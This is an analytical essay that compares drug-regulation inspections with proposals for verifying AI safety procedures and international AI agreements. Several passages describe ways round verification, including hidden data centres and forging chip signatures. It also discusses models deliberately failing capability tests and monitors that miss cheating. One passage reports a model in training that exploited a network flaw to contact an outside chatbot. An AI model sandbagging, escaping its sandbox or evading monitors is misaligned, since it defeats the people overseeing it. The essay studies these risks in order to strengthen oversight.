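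A bigger difficulty for AI is that mutual recognition has worked mainly between friendly governments with similar inspectorates. The FDA's *Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRA)* lists agreements in force only with the EU, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In China and India, the FDA relies heavily on its own visits, including unannounced ones. Even before the FDA could share full inspection reports with allies, Congress had to let it share certain trade secrets with foreign governments, and the FDA then had to certify that each government could protect them. AI developers would want at least as much protection for their methods.

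The FDA's assessments can reveal poor training or a conflict of interest, but they aren't designed to catch a government that is hiding something. Each authority supplies its own list of plants, so a government could leave one off. The authority also has time to prepare for the audit the FDA may observe, because the FDA gets three months' notice of it. European governments have little reason to leave a plant off the list, because their own citizens may take the same medicines. A state that hoped to gain a military or commercial lead from an AI model would have a much stronger motive to hide how it was training that model.

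## The FDA's trial of certifying software developers instead of products

A drug plant usually makes the same product year after year, so one inspection report stays useful for some time. A medical software developer may update its product every few weeks, and a regulator that reviews each version in full will struggle to keep up. In July 2017 the FDA launched a pilot called Software Precertification, or Pre-Cert, to test whether it could appraise the developer and then review less of each product. This is probably the closest medical regulators have come to what some people propose for AI, which is to check a developer's procedures and use the results to support conclusions about models it has not yet built.

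The pilot covered software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device, such as a program that looks for signs of disease in scans. Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, wrote that the agency would help certify whether a company "consistently and reliably engages in high quality software design and testing", as RAPS reported. *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance* lists the nine participants as Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily, and criticises the selection for favouring large corporations. The FDA stopped at nine because federal law requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it demands identical information from ten or more parties.

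### How certification would have worked

In January 2019 the FDA set out the plan in three documents, all titled *Software Precertification Program* (2019): a working model, a test plan and a legal framework. Under the working model, a company would first go through an "excellence appraisal". FDA staff would judge the company on product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and "proactive culture", which roughly means looking for problems before anyone complains. They would interview the engineers and clinicians who did the work and follow selected products through development. The FDA did not intend the appraisal as a compliance audit. The company would choose which of its own measurements to present and which part of its business the appraisal covered. This flexibility suited an industry with many ways of working, but it also let companies choose favourable evidence.

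A company that passed would receive one of two levels of certification. Level 1 companies, which had good practices but little or no record of selling medical products, could release certain low-risk software without review. Level 2 companies, which had a proven record, could also release some moderate-risk software without review. Other products would get a shortened review. The risk category depended on how serious the patient's condition was and on whether the software treated or diagnosed the condition, guided its care, or only provided information. Alon, Stern and Torous (2020), in *Assessing the Food and Drug Administration's Risk-Based Framework for Software Precertification*, give the example of a meditation app that claims to relieve anxiety. The app would need a shortened review if it came from a Level 1 company, but no review if it came from a Level 2 company.

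In a shortened review, the FDA would still examine the clinical data, the tests of whether the software performed as claimed, and the hazards and security threats specific to the product. It would skip much of the paperwork on how the company develops software, because the appraisers would already have examined it. This part of the plan made good sense, since reviewers gain little from rereading about a development process that a company uses for many products.

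After release, the company would monitor clinical results, users' experience and the software's accuracy, reliability and security, and share summaries with the FDA. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a program marks suspected disease on medical images, and the company tracks how often the program reports disease and the radiologist disagrees. When that rate rises, the company finds a software defect and corrects it. This comes fairly close to outcome validation, but the measure catches only false alarms, so a company that tracked nothing else would not notice if the program began to miss tumours.

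### What the companies measured

The FDA collected more than 250 overlapping performance indicators from the participants, public comments and published research. Its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), gives formulas for some of them:

| Indicator | How a company calculates it |
|---|---|
| Rate of complaints | Complaints in a given period, divided by units sold in that period |
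| Defect density | Confirmed defects per thousand lines of code |
| Regression test failure rate | Failed retests of parts that an update should not have affected, divided by all such retests |
| Deployment failure rate | Number of failed releases in the past 30 days |
| User training completeness rate | Help-desk calls caused by inadequate training, divided by all help-desk calls |

A company has good reason to track all of these measures, but they are hard to compare between companies. The deployment failure "rate" is a count, so a company that releases updates daily tends to look worse than one that releases them monthly. The "training completeness" rate goes up as training gets worse. Complaints are a poor guide to errors that users cannot see, since a patient whom an app has wrongly reassured does not yet know that anything is wrong. In *Developing the Software Precertification Program*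 (2020), a progress report, the FDA acknowledged that it had found many measures of usability and reliability but had more trouble finding measures of health benefit.

The appraisers also distinguished levels of maturity in the companies' processes. At the most basic level, a company could show that it had followed its documented procedures (process conformity). More mature companies collected indicators to support the safety of their products, and the most mature could show that they had used those indicators to improve a process or product. The FDA learned more from evidence that processes were working than from the written procedures alone.

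### How the FDA tested the plan

The first test used applications that the FDA had already reviewed. Staff wrote a mock appraisal summary based on visits to the pilot companies and on public comments. They combined it with the product-specific parts of an old application, and experienced reviewers then judged whether they could make a decision from this package. In a mid-2019 update, the FDA reported that the reviewers generally thought they could.

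The final report is less positive about the summaries. The FDA concluded that reviewers needed either a short statement that the company was certified, which they would accept without further examination, or a detailed report to study alongside the product. The short statement saves reviewers the most work but also requires the most trust. Summaries in between "prompted more questions than they answered", especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves.

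The second test used new products. Each company was appraised and then applied as usual. FDA staff built a mock package from the appraisal and parts of the application, and masked the rest. Under the test plan, a separate team would try to reach a decision from the package and could ask to see masked documents if it found gaps. The FDA based its official decisions on the full applications, so the experiment put no patients at risk.

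By September 2020, the FDA had found that reviewers needed the documents connecting a product's clinical evaluation to its intended use and performance. The appraisals added useful context, but reviewers also needed masked information to reach a result comparable to that of an ordinary review. The information they needed varied, and the agency was still trying to find out why.

The pilot also covered few products. The FDA had limited formal use of the new approach to the "De Novo" route, which is for new types of low- to moderate-risk device. When the agency authorises a product this way, it creates a category with its own conditions, which later companies with similar products must also meet. Conditions written for a pilot participant would therefore have applied to companies that had never joined. The FDA also could not require participants to hand over more information than existing law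 required. Participants volunteered a good deal, but the agency struggled to turn it into a consistent method. It had started the appraisals without fixed criteria to avoid narrowing the design too early, and the results were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions.

FDA Law Blog's *FDA Pre-Cert Program Update* complained in 2020 that it was unclear how many companies the FDA had tested and what kind they were. The final report also omits the number of products and how often the mock and ordinary reviews agreed.

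### The FDA's conclusion

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. It called the approach "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities" and said that a new system would need legislation. This conclusion concerns the agency's legal powers, and the FDA did not determine whether a good appraisal of a developer predicts a safe product.

In its report, the FDA judged that appraisals would not be sufficient to replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews "for all moderate-risk devices". It also wanted more development work before naming any low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* (Lenz, 2022) suggests that the agency may have confirmed the need to review moderate-risk devices before sale, even when the developer has passed an appraisal more demanding than ordinary GMP. The FDA's wording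 is slightly weaker, because it leaves open that an appraisal might be enough for some of these devices.

### Critics and supporters

Some critics had doubted from the start that the plan would protect patients. Theodore Lee and Aaron Kesselheim warned in *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Precertification Pilot Program for Digital Health Software* (2018) that it might reduce developers' incentives to study whether their software was safe and effective. Healio's *Experts express concerns about FDA precertification program for health apps* (2018) reported that they were also concerned about its uncertain effects on patients. In October 2018 three Democratic senators, Patty Murray, Elizabeth Warren and Tina Smith, wrote to the FDA about its reliance on software standards and post-sale data to shorten or eliminate pre-sale reviews. According to MedTech Dive, they also asked which laws allowed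 the pilot.

Alon and colleagues applied the plan's risk categories to 120 leading health apps for six conditions and found that 58 would have been exempt from review. They identified no standard measure that separated these from the other 62. The exempt apps were more likely to collect health information such as step counts (41 per cent against 15 per cent), and some raised concerns about privacy. All 40 apps for diabetes and high blood pressure fell into the "non-serious" class. The sample included a few apps that offered no health advice, so the 58 is not an estimate of how many medical products would have escaped review. But the test does show that the exemptions depended heavily on how someone classified an app's purpose.

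Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who advises device companies, objected mainly to the FDA's use of its power. When the agency published its first draft, he described the plan as an exchange of "faster approvals for more FDA authority", in Health Data Management's *FDA unveils working model for software precertification program*. After the pilot ended, he told Al-Faruque (2022), in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, that the FDA had wasted years on a plan it should have known it lacked the authority to carry out. He thought the agency had been trying to create a GMP rule for digital health "on steroids". He preferred that a company agree in advance how its algorithm may change and how it will test each change, and said the FDA had already authorised some products on that basis. An advantage of this approach is that every update has to pass a test of the product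 itself.

People who had been through the appraisals were much more positive. At a 2022 conference covered in RAPS's *MedCon*, Damien McPhillips of Boston Scientific called Pre-Cert a "fabulous program" and said his teams felt empowered by the chance to present their work. Szymon Perkowski of BetterOmics, a data engineering company, liked that staff from across the company answered questions, most of which one quality manager would normally handle. Brendan O'Leary, who led the FDA's digital health centre, recalled that some companies had braced for an inspection and were pleasantly surprised to get a discussion. A discussion may well reveal more about how a company works than a checklist. But these supporters praised the speed of the route and the experience of being appraised, and neither is evidence that patients were safer.

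### The untested link between appraisals and safe products

In an appendix to its final report, the FDA lists three "fundamental premises" of the appraisals. The first is that consistent and rigorous use of appropriate development processes results in safe and effective software. This is plausible, and some of the processes, such as rerunning old tests after an update, have an obvious purpose. But the FDA did not design the pilot to test this premise. The participants were volunteers, and the FDA had no comparison group of badly run developers.

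The trial would have had too few products in any case to show whether the appraisal predicted harm. Suppose that one product in 20 from an ordinary developer causes serious harm, and that nine certified companies release two products each. Even if the appraisal predicted nothing, there would be about a 40 per cent chance (0.95^18) that none of the 18 products caused serious harm. A fair test would need many developers, some with good appraisals and some with bad, and a record of harm that did not depend on what the developers chose to report. By comparison, the study that linked inspections of device plants to later recalls had data from several thousand inspections.

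In addition to a good process, the FDA wanted clinical data for riskier products, a proven record for Level 2 and monitoring after release. Over several years, the monitoring might have shown whether companies with better appraisals made safer products, but the pilot ended before the FDA established any such link. This supports the weaker reading of the claim. The plan came closest to relying on process alone for low-risk products from Level 1 companies. Those products could have reached patients with no product review, even if the developer had never sold a medical product.

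Whether checks of procedures are worth carrying out depends partly on whether they add to other evidence or replace it. The maker of a new drug cannot skip clinical trials because its factory passed an inspection. Under Pre-Cert, a company that passed its appraisal could have skipped some product reviews. If the appraisal turned out to predict nothing, patients would have lost the protection of those reviews for little gain. An appraisal that earned no exemption would mostly have taken time, and it could have produced the records needed to find out whether appraisals predict anything. Likewise, outsiders can usefully start checking an AI developer's procedures before anyone knows how well such checks work, provided that nobody relaxes the tests of its models because it passed.

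## Checking across borders that an AI safety procedure was followed

The companies in the Pre-Cert pilot had volunteered, and the FDA had little reason to suspect them of hiding anything. People who design checks for international AI agreements have to assume that a rival government is willing to cheat and has a state's resources for doing so. They ask how another government could still confirm that developers in the rival country had followed the agreed rules. Without a good answer, each government might refuse to restrain its own developers for fear that the other would secretly carry on.

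OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) asks governments to make monitoring and coordination easier and to encourage international collaboration, so that safety keeps up with what the models can do. OpenAI has also backed a California bill on standards for AI auditors.

### The steps of a check

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call the side that must show compliance the Prover and the side that checks it the Verifier. The Prover could be a company or a government. The paper covers only work that uses thousands of high-end AI chips for months. An agreement might, for example, forbid the wide release of a model produced by such work until tests have measured how much it would help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

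Their plan adapts one that nuclear inspectors use. The Verifier has to confirm that the Prover trained and ran its models as it claims, that those models meet the rules, that the Prover's known data centres did nothing else, and that it has no hidden data centres. A Prover that cheats needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the easiest, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check.

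The developer first declares which chips it controls and what it used them for. For each training run, it supplies the code, the data, the settings and the finished *weights*, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. These are the company's most valuable secrets, and it would least want to show them to a rival government. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest sending them to a small computing centre that both sides have inspected and secured. The centre could take in a great deal of information but release only short answers, such as whether the developer complied.

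The developer also has to keep records while it trains the model. The most important are checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at intervals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds a cryptographic audit trail, a history of changes that is very hard to rewrite without leaving a trace.

The Verifier then re-runs selected parts of the training. It trains the model from one checkpoint, using the declared data and code, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If they match, the developer probably did what it said during that stretch. The Verifier needs far less computing power than the developer because it repeats only a small share of the work. Like testing tablets from a large batch, this catches common faults better than rare ones. If one stretch in 20 were misreported, re-running 50 chosen at random would have a 92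 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If one in a thousand were misreported, the chance would be about 5 per cent.

A developer could report one training run honestly and still carry out a second in secret on the same chips. The Verifier therefore adds up all the declared work and compares it with what the chips could have done in the time. The comparison is difficult because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In one of Scher and Thiergart's examples, a developer declares a run of 10^25 operations but its chips perform 1.5 times as many. A Verifier who allowed for that much repetition without checking it could miss a hidden run half as large as the declared one.

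Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that human inspectors could do some of this work by interviewing staff, auditing documents and training transcripts, and possibly reviewing code. Scher and Thiergart describe a way for inspectors to review code less often. Inspectors record a data centre's power use and network traffic while watching it run its usual, approved programs. Later they compare new readings with that record, and ask to see the code again only if something has changed. To protect secrets, the inspectors might live on site and have limited contact with their home country. They may still struggle to confirm that the chips are running the code they were shown.

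Finally, the Verifier confirms that the model the public uses is the one that testers examined. This matters even with honest companies, because developers have often changed a model between giving it to outside testers and releasing it. The usual proposal relies on a *hash*, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Almost any change to the file produces a different string. A protected part of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, calculates a hash of the weights and the code that runs them, then signs it with a secret key. If the hash from the tests matches the hash from the public service, the model is the same.

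### The parts that don't work yet

Most of these methods need years of development before they can be used, according to Scher and Thiergart. In November 2024, they estimated one to five years for re-running parts of a training run and one to four years for matching models by hash.

Re-running requires a computing centre that rival governments both trust, which Baker and colleagues call "a tall order". The same calculation can also give slightly different results when repeated, so the Verifier has to tell harmless variation from cheating. Baker and colleagues also say that detecting code and data that a developer has designed to fool a re-run is an unsolved problem.

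Matching by hash is closer to ready, since engineers know in principle how to do it. But in 2024 the protected mode on Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip, worked with only one chip at a time, and large models need many. Nvidia also had not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks. A government that owns the building has plenty of time to take a chip apart, and if it extracts the secret key, it can forge the chip's signature.

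Hidden data centres are perhaps the hardest problem. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100 chips draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. A state could spread 100,000 chips over 20 such sites and train one model across all of them. Even if this cost 30 per cent more than using a single site, a state determined to cheat could afford it. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips from the factory, because fewer than 20 plants make them.

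Whistleblowers, interviews and spies need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them the most readily available methods. But their value depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie. The record of drug inspections is somewhat encouraging, since journalists found that many cases of falsified records came to light only when an employee spoke up. But an employee in an authoritarian state would take a much bigger risk and might not know how to reach a foreign inspector.

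Both teams nevertheless think verification is achievable. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology, so an agreement needed soon would depend heavily on inspectors reading code inside data centres. That seems technically right, but both papers largely assume that the United States and China would have the political will to let each other's inspectors in.

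### Safety cases and the need for good ones

These checks can confirm that a developer followed a rule, but someone has to write the rule first. Many proposals would base the rule on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its spread to other industries where a failure can kill people.

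In Scher and Thiergart's version, a developer writes the case and an international body approves or rejects it. The developer might argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it would behave well even though it could cause one, or that AI advisers that have already earned trust consider it safe. Inspectors then check that the developer does what the case promises. For instance, if the argument depends on a filter that blocks dangerous answers, they check that the filter runs wherever the model does. A developer might be tempted to break its promises because the experiments are expensive, or because the case covers only AI research and a drug company would pay well for another use.

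Scher and Thiergart think their methods would probably succeed at this once the technology existed, but they add that "there is still a need to make the safety cases good". Baker and colleagues have the same reservation about rules in general. Even if a Verifier proved beyond doubt that a model scored below the agreed limit on a test of dangerous abilities, a separate analysis would be needed to show that models below the limit are safe. The people who design procedural verification therefore already accept the weaker reading of the claim.

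OpenAI adopted safety cases as a goal in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how, from training to release, the company tries to make models behave as intended, isolates them, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what the models do. A model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before the model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release, according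 to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Some of the company's promises are precise enough for an outsider to check. It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An inspector could ask for a drill and time it, but a successful drill would not show much about how long somebody takes to give the order. On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company stopped the job only after two and a half hours. People were already looking at the problem for most of that time, so a faster shutdown mechanism alone would have saved little time.

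Many other claims are too vague to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general to confirm or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Inspectors face a similar problem at a supplement plant that has set no specification. Cotra, who works with the outside evaluator METR, would have outsiders investigate the risk as scientists do, proposing hypotheses and looking for many kinds of evidence, and then publish as much of that evidence as they can.

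Her objection does not rule out verification, because an agreement could force developers to make more precise claims, as the 35-second limit shows. But it does suggest a danger that governments will write rules about whatever is easy to measure. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision someone has already made. They also complain that AI safety cases tend to rely on testers having found nothing wrong just before release. An aircraft maker would be expected to justify its design decisions from the start, and could not rely on the plane not having crashed in tests. Feakins and colleagues accept that the researchers who write about AI safety cases use rigorous methods and don't intend to produce rubber stamps.

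### What each check resembles in drug regulation

Comparing the proposed checks with those on drugs makes it easier to see what a pass would leave open:

| Check on an AI developer | Closest check on a drug | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run parts of the training | Compare batch records with the work in the factory (GMP) | Whether training in this way produces a safe model |
| Match the released model to the tested one | Confirm that a tablet is the same as those in the trial (GMP) | Whether the tested model was safe |
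| Confirm that testers ran the agreed safety tests | Audit a toxicology laboratory (Good Laboratory Practice) | Whether the tests could have found the danger |
| Search for hidden chips and data centres | Search for unregistered plants | Whether the declared models are safe |
| Review the safety case | Review an application to sell a drug | Depends on the evidence in the case |

Checking that a released model matches the tested one could eventually work better than the equivalent check for drugs. Drug makers leave most tablets untested, but a hash covers the whole file, leaves it intact and can be repeated for every copy. The check also has to cover the tools and filters around the model, which matter as much as the weights, because the same weights can be harmless in a chat window and dangerous with access to a company's servers. Drugs have a milder form of this problem, since a properly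 made tablet can still harm a patient who takes it with the wrong medicine.

### The laboratory that invented its results

Inspectors who confirm that somebody ran the agreed safety tests are checking the evidence about the product rather than the product itself. GMP doesn't cover this, but drug regulators have separate rules that do, called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). They apply to safety studies, mostly on animals, done before a substance is tested in people.

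The rules grew out of fraud at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, which in the 1970s was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35 to 40 per cent of all those done in private US laboratories, according to Rosner and Markowitz in *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It*. The FDA sent an expert to visit because of mistakes and inconsistencies in the laboratory's data. The expert found animals living in unhealthy conditions, incomplete safety data and entirely made-up records, according to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a training resource on research quality.

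The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had registered some pesticides based on the laboratory's data, and many of those products then needed lengthy retesting. In October 1983 a federal judge found three former officials of the laboratory guilty of mail fraud and of making false statements to the government. By then the FDA had found similar problems at other laboratories. The FDA's GLP rules took effect in June 1979, as RQA recounts, and the EPA later wrote its own. The rules cover how a laboratory is run, cares for its animals and documents each study.

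A perfect factory inspection would not have helped here, because the pesticide could have matched its specification exactly even though the evidence that the specification was safe did not exist. GLP inspections protect that kind of evidence. This is a strong argument against the stronger reading of the claim, that procedural checks are worthless until outcomes have been validated. Nobody can validate outcomes with test reports that might be invented, so some checks on procedure have to come first.

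AI developers report many of their own test results, and Scher and Thiergart think such reports alone provide very little confidence. But an outsider with access to the model can repeat some of the tests, much faster than they could repeat a two-year study on rats. Inventing results as crudely as Industrial Bio-Test did would therefore be riskier for an AI developer, provided that outsiders get access to the right model.

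### Tests that follow the rules and miss the harm

A laboratory can follow GLP honestly and still run a study that has little chance of detecting harm. Scientists accused regulators of overlooking this in a dispute about bisphenol A, or BPA, a chemical in some hard plastics and can linings that weakly imitates the hormone oestrogen. In 2008 the FDA concluded in a draft assessment that the amounts of BPA people get from food packaging are safe. It relied mainly on two large industry-funded GLP studies and gave little weight to many smaller academic studies that had reported effects at low doses. The FDA's outside advisers criticised that choice.

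The following year the biologist John Peterson Myers and his colleagues argued that regulators were mistaking good record-keeping for good science. They said one of the two studies had used a strain of rat that responds only weakly to oestrogen, so a lack of effects meant little. Defenders of the GLP studies replied that these used more animals and gave them the chemical by mouth, as people take it in, whereas some of the academic studies were small or used injections. Those are reasonable points, but they too are about design and sensitivity. A GLP audit could not settle the dispute, because the records would have been in order whichever side was right.

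Tests of AI models have the same weakness, and Scher and Thiergart describe several ways it could arise. Testers may have too little time or access to bring out a model's full abilities. Someone may find a better way to prompt the model after the tests. The developer may arrange for the model to do badly, or the model may do badly on purpose. An inspector could then certify a complete and accurate record of a test that the model had deliberately failed. Scher and Thiergart would like developers to prove that their tests brought out enough of a model's abilities, but think this may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

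Toxicology researchers can partly check whether a test would detect a harmful effect by giving some animals a substance already known to cause it. If those animals stay healthy, the test is unreliable. AI developers can similarly try a safety test on a model known to be dangerous in the way the test is meant to detect. A verification agreement could require developers to do this and allow inspectors to confirm that they did, but researchers would first have to build or find the dangerous models.

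### A new model is more like a new drug than a new batch

Even if all these problems were solved and good evidence showed one model to be safe, that evidence might not apply to the model the developer replaces it with, whereas such evidence for a drug would apply to every later batch.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite a 2024 estimate that a major model appeared roughly every 110 days. They think that confidence from an audit of a model's behaviour fades quickly, as people find new ways around its safeguards and as model designs change. Audits of a company's access controls stay useful longer, and audits of who makes its safety decisions stay useful longest. But much of the danger lies in the model's behaviour, and these longer-lasting audits examine the things furthest from it.

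A supporter of procedural verification could reply that the evidence needs to be about the procedure, which may stay the same while the models change. If models that had gone through it turned out safer than others over several generations, that would be a good reason to expect the same of the next one. That is fair, but it assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones in whatever way made the procedure work. OpenAI, for example, says that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat while it reasons, so the company measures this property in each model. A monitor that had caught every instance of cheating by models that do this might catch few by models that don't, even if the developer ran it in exactly the same way.

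For decades, regulators have approved yearly updates to flu vaccines without asking for new trials of whether the vaccine prevents illness. The updates are needed because flu viruses mutate. Each year the World Health Organization recommends which strains a vaccine should protect against, and manufacturers change their products to match. Perhaps regulators could treat updates to an AI model the same way.

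Regulators had several reasons to trust the updated vaccines. Trials had already shown that earlier versions prevented flu, and the updates replaced only the parts that match the circulating strains, leaving the manufacturing process and the way the vaccine works the same. Researchers could also measure antibodies in the blood, which are an imperfect but reasonably well-studied surrogate for protection. After each season, they estimated how well the vaccine had worked. In the United States, these estimates have ranged from under 20 per cent to about 60 per cent, depending largely on how well the vaccine matched the circulating strains. A vaccine could therefore pass every factory inspection two years running and be three times as effective in one year as in the other, and regulators would know this only because researchers measured its effectiveness each season.

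Evidence from earlier versions of a product has also failed to reveal a danger in a later one. In 1976 the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against a strain of swine flu. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, per 100,000 people vaccinated. Earlier flu vaccines had not been clearly linked to the syndrome, and trials with a few thousand people were much too small to detect a risk that rare.

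The flu vaccine therefore shows that not every new version needs its own trial, but it doesn't show that a procedure can do without outcome evidence altogether. The closest AI equivalent would be a lightly adjusted version of a model that already had a good record. Scher and Thiergart hope an audit trail could eventually prove that one model is a slightly altered copy of another, which might help here. Even then, a small change to the weights may cause a large change in behaviour. The case for skipping a new trial is much weaker for a new generation of models with abilities that the last one lacked, especially if nobody has good outcome evidence for the procedure to begin with.

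### How much a check might be worth

The value of a check depends on whether the procedure works. In an invented example, suppose that a new model has a 10 per cent risk of a serious failure, and that a safety procedure cuts the risk to 5 per cent when developers follow it. Suppose also that checks raise the share of developers who follow it from 60 to 95 per cent.

The average risk without checks is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 per cent. With checks it is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 10, or 5.25 per cent. Checking therefore reduces the risk by 1.75 percentage points, a reduction that would be well worth having.

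Now suppose that nobody has shown that the procedure works, and that it has only a 30 per cent chance of having any effect. The expected gain drops to 0.3 × 1.75, or 0.525 points. This is still a gain, so uncertainty alone doesn't make the check pointless.

False assurance might. If people use a model more because it passed, or give it access to more sensitive work, a failure has more chances to do damage. The simplest assumption is that expected harm rises in proportion to this exposure. The table shows how large a rise would cancel the gain:

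| | Procedure known to work | 30 per cent chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk without checks | 7 per cent | 9.1 per cent |
| Average risk with checks | 5.25 per cent | 8.575 per cent |
| Gain from checking | 1.75 points | 0.525 points |
| Rise in exposure that cancels the gain | 33 per cent | About 6 per cent |

If the procedure is known to work, exposure has to rise by a third before the check does more harm than good (7 ÷ 5.25 = 1.33). If the procedure has only a 30 per cent chance of working, a rise of about 6 per cent is enough (9.1 ÷ 8.575 = 1.06). It seems plausible that an official pass could increase the use of a model by that much.

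By the same calculation, if a pass raised exposure by 20 per cent, a government would need to be at least 74 per cent confident that the procedure works before it could expect checking to reduce harm. If exposure did not rise, any confidence above zero would be enough. Evidence about outcomes therefore matters more when a pass is likely to raise exposure sharply.

The example leaves out the benefits people usually get from using a model more, which a fair account would weigh against the harm. It also leaves out the cost of inspections and the risk that they expose secrets. Developers that follow the procedure only when watched may be more dangerous than the others, which would make checks more valuable than they appear from the averages. A 30 per cent chance would also be far too low for some steps. The reason for keeping an untested model away from the internet is clear without a trial,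 although a developer can still do this badly.

Whatever the immediate gain, early checks also build records and habits that governments will need later. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes, and for teams that try to defeat each method, so that governments considering an agreement can choose from methods that have already been tested. Some of this work can't be done afterwards. A Verifier can re-run old training only if the developer saved the checkpoints and data at the time, and the studies of drug and device inspections were possible only because the FDA had kept its results for years.

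This is a good reason to start keeping records and practising inspections, but a weaker reason to announce that a model has passed. Governments could run a pilot, record the results alongside later failures, and publish as much of the evidence as secrecy allows, without certifying any model.

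## Outcome evidence for AI safety procedures

An AI counterpart to the clinical trial would have to define a safety procedure precisely enough for another developer to repeat it, and compare models or users with the procedure to similar ones without it. It would have to count harm in real use, or measure something that researchers had already checked against such harm. The result would also have to hold for later models.

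Researchers could randomise either users or models. If they randomise users, half get a version with the safeguard and half get one without it. This works well for studying harm to the users themselves, such as bad medical advice, but badly for harm to others, because someone whose bank account is emptied with a chatbot's help belongs to neither group. It would also be wrong to withhold a safeguard against a grave danger just to see what happens, although a company that introduces a new safeguard gradually could choose the early users at random. If researchers randomise models, they train several with the procedure and several without it. A leading model costs too much to train repeatedly, so they use small models and hope the results also apply to leading models.

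### Where researchers have counted outcomes

Some of the best outcome data on any AI product come from driverless cars. By its own analysis, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in about 180 crashes that reportedly injured someone, 82 per cent fewer than the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. They were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had.

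Waymo estimates the human figure from police reports, adjusting for the parts of each city where its cars drive most and adding crashes that nobody reported to the police. A federal study estimates that 32 per cent of crashes with injuries go unreported. Adding these crashes favours Waymo, but without them the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. The comparison leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

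An outside study supports Waymo's figures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles driven by people. According to the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile. In Austin, its overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers', but the sample there was small.

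Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are ready, and describes the crash figures as "retrospective validation" of how they perform on the road. These figures come close to outcome evidence for a procedure, but they compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, not with Waymo cars released without a safety case. The cars might owe their record mainly to good sensors. Passengers can rely on the record whatever its cause, but the cause matters to a regulator that wants to know whether another company's cars would be as safe if that company followed the same steps.

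The figures also depend on rules that have no equivalent for chatbots. Federal regulators require operators of driverless cars to report every crash with an alleged injury, the company knows how many miles its cars drove, and the police have long recorded crashes by human drivers. Nobody has agreed on what chatbot incident would be equivalent to a car crash, or keeps similar records of the harm people do without a chatbot.

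Harm from chatbots can still be measured if researchers pick one type and run an experiment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's politics without their noticing. They built their own chatbot, with web search and the other usual features, and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for another eight weeks:

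- One group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.
- A control group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The remaining group used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation with one that openly tried to change their mind.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 0.034 standard deviations, which was too small to distinguish from chance. One open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations. If support were a yes-or-no vote, these effects would equal about 1 and 21 percentage points.

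The covert chatbot had so little effect partly because the subject rarely came up in its conversations. After five weeks only a third of its users had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even so, 40 per cent of its users never encountered it. If the whole effect came from the other 60 per cent, it would average about 0.057 standard deviations among them, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

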